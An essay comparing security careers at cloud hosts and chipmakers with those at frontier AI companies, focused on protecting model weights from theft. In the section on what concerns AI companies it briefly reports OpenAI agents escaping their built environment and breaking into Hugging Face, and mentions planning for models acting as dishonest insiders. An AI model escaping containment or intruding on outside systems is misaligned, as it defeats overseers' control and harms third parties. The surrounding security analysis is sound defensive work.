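Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the security of its model weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, the scope still includes corporate espionage and still excludes sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also acknowledges that its attack surface is growing as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity. It expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes other ways of copying its models' abilities.

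ai.rud.is lists ten of Anthropic's security controls. Three apply to its use of the cloud:

- restrictions on where it stores data
- hourly logins for privileged users
- a ban on privileged commands from unapproved locations

The host's systems presumably enforce at least some of these controls, so an intruder who took over those systems might bypass the controls. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls, and readers can't tell which six.

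The August report also describes a case involving another kind of partner, data-labeling companies. In April, contractors at these companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and got a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, but Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two weeks. The contractors didn't reach any weights, but they used their legitimate access to one system to get to something more valuable, as a host's technician might.

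### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires security controls for models that reach "High" capability. It gives examples, such as access limits, supply-chain security and independent audits, but doesn't adopt one of RAND's security levels. These categories are broad enough to cover hosts, but an outsider can't learn from them what Oracle or TensorWave must do before holding OpenAI's weights.

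Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, recommends security levels based on RAND's scale, from SL2 for several kinds of dangerous capability to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. A developer that followed RAND's benchmarks in full would also have to meet the benchmarks' requirements for hosts.

Google can meet such requirements more easily because it largely hosts its own models. It already owns Gemini, so its executives have no need to steal it from a customer. Google still has to protect Gemini from its own employees, as Linwei Ding's theft of its chip designs shows.

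## What security staff at these firms do

AI companies promise many protections that staff at hosts and chipmakers have to carry out. Seventeen advertisements for US jobs describe much of this work. Six come from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, seven from the neoclouds CoreWeave and Fluidstack, two from Nvidia, and two from Equinix, a large colocation operator.

The 17 ads came from searches for company names and job titles, so they aren't a random sample, and neoclouds are probably overrepresented. All the jobs were advertised or still open in 2026, except Microsoft's, which is undated and has closed. A few other listings add detail on roles that the 17 barely cover, such as building a hypervisor.

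### Changing the chip or the cloud itself

Nvidia's *Senior Hardware Security Architect, GPU* works on chips that are still being designed. The architect writes tests that run on a model of the GPU, reviews the hardware and firmware designs, and helps define new security features. Nvidia asks for three to five years in hardware development, a master's degree or similar experience, and good C or C++ skills. This kind of work could produce the memory isolation the SL5 draft calls for. Improvements reach everyone who buys the finished chip, but only once it is on sale.

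Other Nvidia engineers run the service that checks whether a chip is genuine. Nvidia's *Senior Software Engineer, Attestation Services* (2026) requires at least 12 years of experience with large systems, and the job includes writing the rules for judging a device's evidence. A badly written rule could let a compromised server receive the key to a model's weights. Nvidia's target for the service is at least 99.9% uptime, which allows nearly nine hours of outage a year. During an outage, a customer that relied on the service alone couldn't release keys to new servers.

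A Principal Security Engineer at Microsoft writes firmware for roots of trust and for hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys. These modules are meant to stop anyone from extracting a signing key like the one intruders used against Microsoft in 2023.

At Amazon, the people who build the isolation between customers are mostly software engineers. Amazon has advertised for a kernel and hypervisor engineer to develop the Nitro hypervisor, the lowest layer of its cloud software. Customers may not have to turn this isolation on, since the new Isolation Engine is always active on Graviton5 servers, according to Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. Amazon's job posting *Security Engineer, AWS Security* (2026) is for an engineer who works alongside these software teams, fixing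 code and building automatic checks to replace manual reviews. Amazon asks for only two years of experience.

Three more Amazon teams work on keys and access:

- Amazon's *Software Development Engineer, AWS Cryptography* (2026) joins a team that distributes credentials to millions of machines.
- Amazon's *Software Development Engineer* post is in the team that encrypts stored data.
- Amazon's *Sr. Software Development Engineer, AWS Proactive Security* builds cryptographic systems that let customers verify who accessed their resources and when.

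The last of these bears on Habryka's worry that a host's staff could alter the logs. A record that customers can verify would make it harder to tamper with them unnoticed, though it wouldn't cover physical access to the data hall.

### Looking after the servers

Cloud providers' engineers install the chipmakers' fixes. CoreWeave's *Staff Security Engineer, Firmware Security* tracks the firmware on every server, GPU and network card, checks its signatures, and enforces minimum versions. The engineer also plans staged updates so that a bad one affects a few machines rather than disabling the whole fleet. CoreWeave wants at least eight years of experience, including substantial work on server or device firmware.

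Fluidstack's *Information Security Engineer, Bare Metal* has a similar job but follows each server from its supplier to its disposal. The duties include replacing BMC credentials, logging who uses them, and checking that nobody has altered the firmware. Fluidstack calls BMCs "one of the most under-defended surfaces in the industry", which fits the open BMC network that SemiAnalysis found at another provider. Fluidstack also says in the ad that it plans for attackers at the level of nation-states.

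These engineers work on the hardware and firmware that the model runs on. Anyone who can change the firmware on every server could also help a thief steal the model, so these engineers are attractive targets for bribery or blackmail.

Supply-chain staff try to catch bad equipment before it arrives. Google's *Security Engineer, Data Center Network Device Security* (2026) reviews network equipment from outside vendors and sets requirements for how it starts up. Google wants the engineer to use AI to examine firmware, including programs without source code, so part of this checking is already automated. CoreWeave's *Senior Threat Intelligence Specialist (Supply Chain & Geopolitical Security)* studies threats to suppliers rather than the equipment itself.

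### Attacking, watching and investigating

Some staff break into their employer's systems. CoreWeave's *Offensive Security Engineer* (2026) runs penetration tests and *red team* exercises, which imitate real attacks, and reviews other engineers' code. Someone in this job could have found most of the mistakes SemiAnalysis reported, since those involved known flaws and carelessly chosen settings. CoreWeave asks for five years of offensive security work and experience with Linux and container management.

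Amazon and Nvidia also test products before customers depend on them. Amazon's *Security Engineer, Platform Security (Firmware, Hardware, Virtualization), AWS Security* attacks servers and the software closest to the hardware. Amazon prefers candidates who have tested the physical security of machines, a skill that matters more since the TEE.fail attack. Nvidia's *Offensive Hardware Security Researcher* (2026) looks for weaknesses in GPU designs. Nvidia offers $184,000 to $356,500 for the role.

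Detection and response staff deal with real intruders. Amazon's *Security Engineer, AWS Security Incident Response* (2026) investigates signs of unauthorized activity and advises on what to fix. Fluidstack's *Security Engineer, Corp IT* watches for phishing, stolen login tokens and dishonest employees at a company that expects its workforce to grow tenfold. The Fluidstack job protects office systems, which hold no model weights but often contain the credentials of people who manage servers.

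CoreWeave's *Senior Security Engineer, Insider Risk* writes rules that flag unusual downloads or access to sensitive files. When an alarm goes off, the engineer reconstructs what the employee did. Linwei Ding got past this kind of rule at Google by copying text into a notes app, and CoreWeave expects its engineer to look for such gaps. The data comes from laptops, cloud accounts and office software, so the job is better suited to catching someone who takes designs or passwords than to catching a technician who opens a server.

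The *Senior Insider Threat Investigator*, also at CoreWeave, investigates people, who may include executives. An investigator who reports to those executives would still have trouble stopping a theft they had ordered.

### Guarding the building and its controls

Fluidstack's *Senior Data Center Physical Security Engineer* listing has the clearest link to a frontier developer, because it names Anthropic, Google and Meta as companies Fluidstack works with. The *Director of Security* listing says that model weights are on Fluidstack's infrastructure. The director manages guard companies, chooses locks and cameras, sets up a central monitoring room, and shows customers' auditors around.

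The director will also "build the entire security program from scratch", according to the ad. This may be an exaggeration, since recruiters like to promise candidates a fresh start. But Fluidstack is building sites for Anthropic, so it would be worrying if its physical security program were still at such an early stage.

Fluidstack's *Physical Security Engineer, R&D* (2026) designs locks, cameras and perimeters for a *reference design*, a standard plan that the company can use at many sites. A good idea or a mistake in that plan could therefore affect every new building.

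The two Equinix jobs are further from frontier AI. The *Senior Manager, Physical Security Enablement* runs security equipment and contractors at data centers across the eastern Americas, and the ad doesn't mention AI models. The *Facility Security Officer* (2026) handles clearances, visitor requests and inspections for government work at one data center. For this job, Equinix wants applicants with experience of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for secure rooms. The SL5 draft borrows from those rules, so an AI company that decided to build to SL5 would need people who know this paperwork.

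CoreWeave's *Senior Network Security Engineer, Operational Technology* (2026) describes a job protecting the computers that run power, cooling and door systems. The engineer lists every connected device, separates their networks from others, restricts remote access, and tests plans for recovering from a break-in. This work mainly keeps AI models running, but it also helps prevent theft, since someone who took over the door system could let a thief in.

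### Pay, experience and nationality

The pay figures below are yearly base salaries, and most of the employers add stock or bonuses. The last two columns are judgments based on the duties in the ads.

| Work | Advertised base pay | Who benefits | Connection to frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU design | Nvidia: $152,000–287,500 | Every buyer of the chip | Protects weights in use |
| Attestation | Nvidia: $224,000–431,250 | Every customer that uses the service | Helps decide which servers get the key |
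| Root-of-trust firmware | Microsoft: $142,800–274,800 | Customers across Microsoft's cloud | Protects keys and startup checks |
| Hypervisor and isolation | Amazon: $136,000–184,000 | Customers across Amazon's cloud | Protects weights in server memory |
| Keys and access records | Amazon: $143,700–194,400; Amazon: $168,100–227,400 | Customers that use these services | Protects stored weights |
| Server firmware | CoreWeave: $188,000–275,000; Fluidstack: $230,000–310,000 | One provider's customers | Controls the layer beneath the weights |
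| Supply chain | Google: $147,000–211,000; CoreWeave: $210,000 | One provider's customers | Indirect |
| Offensive testing | Amazon: $159,300–202,400; CoreWeave: $188,000–275,000 | One provider's customers; every chip buyer at Nvidia | Finds routes to the weights |
| Detection and insider risk | CoreWeave: $165,000–242,000 | One provider's customers | Mostly protects credentials and designs |
| Physical security | Equinix: $114,000–170,000; Equinix: $150,000–224,000; Fluidstack: $300,000–400,000 | One site, one region or all of a company's sites | Controls who can touch the servers |
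| Building controls | CoreWeave: $164,000–242,000 | One provider's sites | Keeps the model running |

Pay depends heavily on seniority, so the table doesn't show which work is most valuable. For example, Amazon's isolation job requires two years of experience, which explains much of the gap between its pay and that of Nvidia's attestation job.

The neoclouds in this sample ask for more experience than the hyperscalers. In the security engineer ads that state a minimum, CoreWeave and Fluidstack ask for five to eight years, while Amazon, in two ads, and Google, in one, ask for two years. A neocloud that is still building its security team presumably needs people who can work without much supervision. Someone early in their career may therefore find it easier to start at a hyperscaler.

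All four full CoreWeave ads also include an export-control condition. US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum meet it automatically. Anyone else must either be allowed to see the controlled information without a license or be likely to get a license, and CoreWeave may decline to apply for one.

Only two of the 17 ads require a government clearance or eligibility for one, and both jobs seem to involve government customers. Equinix's security officer must be eligible for a clearance. Google's *Senior Security Software Engineer, Emerging On-prem AI infrastructure* (2026) must hold a top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. The Google job pays $174,000 to $252,000 and involves operating-system and hardware security for AI equipment on customers' premises.

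Nvidia's two full ads mention no clearance, even though a dishonest chip architect could harm far more AI customers than a security officer at one site. Microsoft's ad for a firmware engineer requires a background check on hiring and every two years afterward, but doesn't specify how thorough the check is. The SL5 draft proposes checks every 13 months for people with its highest clearance.

### Writing the standards

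Staff at infrastructure firms can also influence what other companies have to do by advising on standards. NIST held an online workshop on July 22 and 23 to collect input for its AI data-center standards. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) links this effort to the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

The agenda published by NIST (2026) lists several speakers from infrastructure firms:

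- Lowell Wofford of AWS compared security for AI with security for scientific supercomputers, the same comparison that underlies NIST's draft.
- Alex Dent of the chip designer Qualcomm spoke about confidential computing with memory that can also process data.
- Luca Maria Castiglione and Isaac Matthews of the server maker HPE covered trusted execution environments and attestation involving several parties. Their colleague Soumyendu Sarkar discussed AI agents that manage a data center's computing, cooling and energy.
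- Amy Chang of Cisco, which makes network equipment, spoke about resilient data centers.

Wofford, an Amazon employee, also co-chaired the discussion group on computing infrastructure, so he helped collect other people's views as well as presenting his own. Two people from the US military's supercomputing program led the group on buildings, power and staff.

The agenda lists no speaker from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, a neocloud or a colocation operator, though their staff may have attended or sent written comments. Between them, these firms run many of the buildings and servers that hold frontier models, and their engineers could probably tell NIST things it didn't hear from the speakers. The agenda also doesn't show whether NIST took anyone's advice, and the revised draft will be better evidence of that.

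Security staff at these firms can also contribute through the SL5 Task Force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes about 50 participants in two groups. The executive group includes data-center operators and chip providers. The technical group includes security staff from AI companies, as well as hardware and security engineers whose employers the page doesn't name. An engineer at a company that hosts AI models might therefore need to join the technical group or have a manager in the executive group.

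Standards work is sometimes part of the job. Nvidia expects its attestation engineer to promote and implement the IETF's general design for remote attestation. Engineers from competing companies worked together on the Caliptra root of trust, according to Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*. Such work probably has a more reliable effect than a workshop talk, because the companies doing it can build the result into their products.

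### What the advertisements leave out

Job ads list duties but rarely state who makes the final decision. Google offers $307,000 to $427,000 for its *Principal Engineer, AI Products and Infrastructure Security* (2026) and asks for 15 years of experience. The engineer will be the most senior technical leader for AI product security in their part of Google Cloud, but Google still wants someone who can "influence without authority". None of the 17 ads states that the employee can keep an unsafe server or building out of service if managers disagree.

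That power would matter most at a company trying to expand quickly. Fluidstack says it wants to deploy computing capacity faster than anyone else, and plans to go from 1 gigawatt in 2026 to 10 in 2027. Its bare-metal engineer is supposed to review new hardware before the company commits to it, but the job ad doesn't cover what happens if the review would delay an opening.

It is also unclear from the ads how much of the work is for frontier AI companies. Nvidia's attestation service covers cars as well as data centers, and the hardware group in Microsoft's ad also supports Bing and Xbox Live. An engineer in either job could spend a year on something that no frontier developer uses. But work on a shared product can protect a frontier model even if no one on the team has frontier developers in mind, provided the model's developer uses the product. For example, an AI company that rents servers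 without a hypervisor gains little from a better one.

Amazon's *Security Engineer II, AGI/AI Security* (2026) states its purpose more clearly, which is to secure Amazon's own AI models and applications. This makes the role more like a security job at an AI company than like the other Amazon roles. For most of the other jobs, an applicant would have to ask in an interview who can overrule a security decision and which customers the team serves, though the employer may not be free to name the customers.

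## How this career path compares with security work at an AI company

An applicant who can't find out which customers a cloud provider's team protects could apply to an AI company instead, where this is obvious. Most published career advice favors AI companies. Some of it treats cloud providers and chipmakers as places to train, but the main guides don't discuss jobs at colocation operators.

### What career advisers have recommended

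In a 2019 post, Zabel and Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy predicted that states would try to steal technology from the leading AI projects. They thought someone on an AI project's security team could do a lot of good if that person was better than the likely replacement or understood AI risks better. Their best guess was that newcomers should first train at Google, another big technology company or an intelligence agency, though the people they consulted disagreed about this. One reader replied that the post had prompted them to apply for a six-month security rotation at Google.

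Bloomfield gave similar advice in a career review for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their work to do good. The review recommends learning at an organization that already has good security, then moving to one that does important work.

*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the head of the RAND team that studied weight theft. Nevo wanted more security specialists to prepare for future models, and he suggested working at AI companies, research organizations, governments and think tanks. He didn't suggest chipmakers, though their engineers are best placed to fix one problem he raised, that GPU firmware usually goes unaudited.

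In her 2025 talk, Thiergart told security specialists to join an AI company's security team if they could, because those teams would eventually have to deploy the protections. She advised people working elsewhere to build what those teams' technical leads say they need. She expected SL5 to require help from the hyperscalers but didn't suggest working for one.

*The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, by Chaver of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also calls a security job at a frontier AI company the most direct route. Chaver estimates that about 120 people, equivalent to roughly 40 to 60 working full time, have significantly advanced AI infrastructure security with threats to humanity's survival in mind. The field is short of midcareer engineers from hyperscalers, so Chaver mostly treats those companies as a source of recruits. But Chaver hopes that people with hardware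 experience will develop protections for data centers rather than new monitoring software for AI companies.

The shortages are worst in infrastructure security, hardware and *verification* (checking how companies and countries use their AI chips), according to 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a 2026 career review. Hosts and chipmakers do a lot of infrastructure and hardware work, but the review's list of top employers includes only AI companies, government institutes, think tanks and small specialist organizations. Two of the AI companies, Google DeepMind and xAI, belong to firms that also host Anthropic's models, but the review doesn't mention those firms' hosting work.

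80,000 Hours' 2023 review *AI hardware* values jobs at Nvidia and cloud providers mainly for the skills, connections and credentials they provide. It covers hardware expertise in general and focuses mostly on policy and research, so it offers limited evidence about security jobs.

These advisers broadly agree, but most of them come from the same small community. Zabel, Muehlhauser and Chaver worked for the same funder, and 80,000 Hours published both career reviews, Bloomfield's article and the Nevo interview. None of them compares what security staff have achieved at AI companies with what they have achieved at hosts. Hosts may be missing from a list of employers only because nobody looked at them closely.

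### How many developers a job protects

The best argument for working at a host or chipmaker is that one piece of work can protect several AI developers, whereas a security engineer at Anthropic mainly protects Claude. In the same way, Google's reviews of Intel TDX helped customers of competing clouds.

Anthropic keeps copies of Claude at several hosts. An engineer who improves Anthropic's key service can protect the copies at every host that relies on it, while an engineer at Lambda protects only what is on Lambda's machines. A chip designer can protect more than either, because the same feature can protect several developers at many hosts, but only on chips from the designer's own company.

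Protecting several developers is also less valuable if a thief would be satisfied with any frontier model, because better protection for three companies could push the thief toward a fourth.

Security staff at AI companies sometimes help outsiders too. A writer for the security newsletter tl;dr sec who joined OpenAI reports that the company has spent millions of dollars securing open-source software and critical infrastructure. As a new employee, the writer may be too generous about OpenAI's motives, but work on widely used software could protect hosts as well as OpenAI.

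### How much of the work concerns frontier models

Security staff at a large cloud provider spend much of their time on banks, shops and other ordinary customers. Even a job with "AI" in its title may not focus on protecting frontier models. CoreWeave's listing for a *Staff AI Security Engineer* includes managing employees' unapproved use of AI tools and preventing data leaks through them. This work protects CoreWeave as a user of AI more than it protects the model weights its customers store there.

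AI companies also have routine security work, such as stopping phishing and managing laptops. 80,000 Hours describes many AI security positions as conventional cybersecurity with AI tools. Bloomfield warns that some organizations employ security staff mainly to satisfy regulators and business customers, which often leads to "security theatre". An AI company that sells to large businesses could have the same problem.

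Some frontier risks arise mostly inside AI companies. Thiergart says algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect than weights because they can fit in a few lines of code. A thief could use them to speed up a competitor's research or plan better sabotage. A host can encrypt an AI company's storage, but it can't stop an AI researcher from describing a training method to a friend.

AI companies also decide which files, tools and networks their own AI agents can reach, though a host can help by isolating machines. Both Thiergart and 80,000 Hours want security teams to plan for models that act like dishonest insiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they first had to escape an environment that OpenAI had built.

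### Who can insist on a protection

Staff at an AI company can limit how many of their colleagues have access to the weights. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example in which 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them. If they act independently, the chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With ten such employees, it falls to 18%. The 98% is only an assumption, but the example shows why giving fewer people access is valuable, and a host can't do that for the AI company.

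A security team at an AI company may be able to choose hosting providers, set contract terms and control the decryption keys. But it can't build memory isolation into Nvidia's next chip or secure the doors at Hut 8's data centers, so it has to persuade those companies to provide those protections.

Employers' incentives matter as well as access. Anthropic spent heavily to develop Claude, so its managers have a financial reason to support a security engineer who wants stricter rules to prevent theft. If a host let the model be stolen, it would lose customers' trust and might pay penalties, but it would not lose a product of its own. An AI company can narrow this gap by writing large penalties into its contract with the host.

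*Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues against all jobs at frontier AI companies and doubts that employees can steer these companies. Employees would first have to gain influence, then use it against the company's financial interests without adopting its views. This is a strong objection to joining a company to slow it down. It applies less to someone who wants tighter controls on access to model weights, since these also protect the company's property.

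Some evidence suggests that employees can influence AI companies on other matters. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says OpenAI made clarifications and commitments after employees raised concerns about its political activities. The page promotes career advice to OpenAI's staff, which gives 80,000 Hours a reason to pick successful examples, and it includes little about how often such efforts fail.

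### Whether the next applicant would do as well

Taking a job does less good if the next applicant would have done it equally well. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser thought small organizations had particular trouble hiring because large technology companies offered security experts more prestige and six- to seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy had been looking for its own security specialist since February 2018 without success. Frontier AI companies now pay a lot and are prestigious employers, so they probably find hiring easier than Open Philanthropy did. They still compete for a limited number of people with the right skills.

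Bloomfield argues that a hire who understands an organization's mission can do much more than an equally skilled person who doesn't. A reader objected that employers could explain their concerns. Someone replied that a company with altruistic goals had explained them clearly to its security contractors, who still wrote policies meant to reassure business customers, including a warning to staff not to lose the company a sale.

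The example supports Bloomfield, but it doesn't show that a mission-minded person would make the biggest difference at an AI company. The tl;dr sec writer says that several interviewers at OpenAI brought up their moral responsibility to secure the world's software without being asked. Someone with similar concerns might stand out more at a cloud provider, where fewer colleagues may be thinking about stolen frontier models. For example, an engineer there might persuade the team to take more care inspecting repaired servers that will soon hold model weights.

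That only works if the job leaves room for such decisions. An engineer whose manager assigns every task will probably do much the same work as the next applicant, whatever their motives.

A neocloud that is slow to update its systems may offer more room for improvement. Nanos and colleagues say the largest AI companies are building a supply chain of many vendors, so a neocloud without a frontier AI customer today could have one soon.

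Chaver's figure of 120 people could make either kind of job look more neglected than it is, because it counts only people who have advanced the field with threats to humanity's survival in mind. A firmware engineer at Amazon who has never thought about such threats presumably isn't included, but may still protect Claude every day.

### Skills, pay and the cost of waiting

Hyperscalers are good places for beginners to learn. Bloomfield recommends starting somewhere with experienced mentors and well-run security, partly because small organizations may not have time to train people. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues in AI security may lack security experience and that newcomers often get little feedback. An established security team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft can offer more supervision. In the sample of job ads, the hyperscalers also asked for less experience than the neoclouds did.

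Chipmakers teach skills that are hard to get elsewhere. 80,000 Hours says the most useful hardware knowledge comes from years of studying or working with chips. Engineers with this knowledge can later move to AI companies, some of which now need it. OpenAI, for example, recruits people to secure its own AI hardware, from the chip to the data center.

Someone who spends four years training at a cloud provider before helping to protect a frontier model could miss the period when protection matters most. 80,000 Hours calls AI security unusually time-sensitive and tells people with security experience to start applying immediately. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the work needed to reach SL5 should happen within one to two years. A job that provides good training doesn't carry this risk if it also involves protecting frontier models from the start.

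High pay can also make people stay longer than they planned. The 80,000 Hours hardware review warns that people may remain in industry when they could do more good in policy or research for less money. It suggests saving more than usual, donating everything above a certain income, or staying close to people who share one's values. AI companies also pay well, so people who join them will probably face the same temptation.

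An experienced engineer who leaves a host for an AI company also loses the use of what they know about the host's internal systems and whose approval a change needs. At a large cloud, this can take a long time to learn. Giving it up makes more sense for someone in a general role than for someone who already runs the service that decides which servers receive keys.

### Freedom to speak about problems

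Employees of frontier developers have a legal protection in California that staff at most cloud providers, data-center operators and chipmakers probably lack. Under the state's AI safety law, SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish a *covered employee* for reporting certain dangers, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. According to the text on FindLaw, the law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company.

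Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as the danger that certain uses or actions of an AI model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger can come from how the developer stores the model, so badly protected weights might qualify.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, covered employees are people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though the boundaries of this group are unclear. A security engineer who guards weights at Anthropic seems likely to be covered, at least if California law governs the employment contract.

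An engineer at a neocloud that doesn't develop frontier models would not have this protection. Working closely with a developer probably wouldn't help, because lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Google is both a host and a frontier developer, but it isn't clear whether a Google Cloud engineer who reports poor protection of another company's model would be covered. Other whistleblower laws may protect people at any of these firms who report ordinary lawbreaking.

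*Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against joining an AI company as a potential whistleblower, even if whistleblowers have legal protection. The post argues that only senior staff will see the most important information, that a person can usually blow the whistle only once, and that outsiders may not find the evidence convincing. Staff at a company that hosts AI models would have even more trouble warning about a model's abilities, since they mostly see servers and traffic, but they might be the only people who could warn that the servers are unsafe.

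The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) finds that the current arrangements for disclosing and fixing cloud vulnerabilities are inadequate for AI. Chip researchers can sometimes publish their work, as Google did with its findings about Intel's technology. Someone who investigates break-ins for a cloud provider is less likely to get permission to publish.

### Side effects of making AI infrastructure safer

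Security work at a host could speed up AI by helping the company attract customers. For example, a bank that didn't trust a cloud with its data might start using AI there once the cloud offered confidential computing. The 80,000 Hours hardware review warns more generally that work on AI hardware could produce cheaper or better chips. A student who looked into hardware careers raised the same concern in a 2021 post, *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?*

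These warnings apply more to people who make chips faster than to people who make them more secure. Confidential computing can even slow a cluster down. Weak security could also speed AI up, because a theft might let a competitor catch up with the leader. Zabel and Muehlhauser feared that thefts would intensify a race between AI projects and leave less time for safety research. It's hard to say which effect is larger, but one security engineer probably changes the pace of AI much less than one engineer who improves a chip's performance.

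*Several promising software engineers have asked me* conflicts with this defense of jobs at AI companies. It argues that most safety work at those companies enables or excuses the development of more powerful models. It doesn't discuss hosts or security work in particular, but someone who agrees with it shouldn't regard a host as neutral, because hosts and chipmakers supply the machines that all the frontier companies use.

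A host's protections also help every customer, including those that don't deserve it. Bloomfield considers security jobs less likely to do harm than other technology jobs because the victims of a hack are often people who trusted the company with their information. But the same cloud may protect both a hospital's records and a government's surveillance program. A host that can't see what runs inside a protected machine will also have more trouble noticing that a customer is training a dangerous model on it.

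Some of the same technology, such as attestation, could help inspectors confirm that an AI company is keeping to an agreement. 80,000 Hours lists this kind of verification among the most useful areas of AI security. An attestation engineer may help customers keep secrets and also help regulators check on those customers, depending on what the customers have to disclose.

Chaver mentions two larger dangers, which apply to security work at AI companies as much as at hosts. If nobody can steal the most powerful model, its owner may gain too much power. A rival country that can't catch up through theft might also attack first. Security work at a host is somewhat less likely to concentrate power in one AI company because it usually protects several competitors. It could still increase the advantage of the country where those competitors are based.

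### An illustrative calculation

A rough way to compare jobs is to multiply three of these factors: the number of frontier developers the work protects, the share of the person's time spent on relevant work, and the share of the work's value that would be lost if the next applicant took the job. All the inputs below are invented.

| Job | Developers reached | Share of time | Difference from next hire | Product |
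|---|---|---|---|---|
| General security at a cloud provider | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Security at an AI company | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Shared hardware protections at a cloud provider | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.48 |

The general cloud job ranks last because most of the work is for other customers. It would match the AI company job only if the engineer spent two-thirds of their time on frontier models. The hardware job ranks first, but narrowly. If two developers used the protection instead of three, its product would fall to 0.32, below the AI company job's.

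The table assumes that a hire makes a bigger difference at an AI company than at a cloud provider. If the figure for the AI company were also 0.2, the job there would score only 0.16. A candidate who knows that a team at either type of firm has failed to fill a post for a year should use a higher figure.

It also counts a developer as fully reached even if most copies of its model are hosted elsewhere. If each developer's risk were split equally among four hosts, an engineer at one host would address only a quarter of it, which would reduce the reach from 3 to 0.75 and the hardware job's product to 0.12. A chipmaker's engineer could still have a reach of 3 if all four hosts used the same protected chips.

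The most important factor missing from this calculation is how much risk each control removes. If the AI company engineer's work removed three times as much risk per developer as the shared hardware protection, the AI company job would come out ahead, 1.2 to 0.48. If the hardware protection stopped an attack that nothing else could, the hardware job might come out far ahead. Nobody has reliable figures for the risk removed, so the calculation is more useful for comparing two particular offers than for ranking types of employer.

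### Questions to ask an employer

Answers about the past year are more informative than a job description. These questions are for hosts and chipmakers:

- **Do any frontier developers use the product or building this team protects?** If the names are confidential, the employer may still be able to say how many there are.
- **What did the last person in this job work on in a typical month?** This helps reveal whether the frontier work is a main duty or an occasional request.
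- **When did a security concern last delay a launch, and who decided?** A manager who can't think of an example may not have much authority.
- **How long does an urgent fix take to reach every server?** A good answer includes a number and explains what happens to machines that miss the deadline.
- **What isn't getting done because this job is vacant?** If the rest of the team is already covering everything, another hire may add little.
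- **Can staff publish flaws they find, and does the contract limit what they may tell regulators?** A lawyer should read the contract if the answer is vague.
- **What can the company's own AI team learn about customers from the cloud business?** This applies to hosts that also develop models.

At an AI company, a candidate could ask these questions instead:

- **Which protections for the weights depend on a host, and how does the company check them?** The answer should cover more than the host's certificates.
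- **Can the security team refuse to put weights at a new site?** It's also worth asking whether the team has ever done so.
- **How much of this job involves weights, algorithmic secrets or AI agents?** Some security jobs at AI companies are mainly about office systems.
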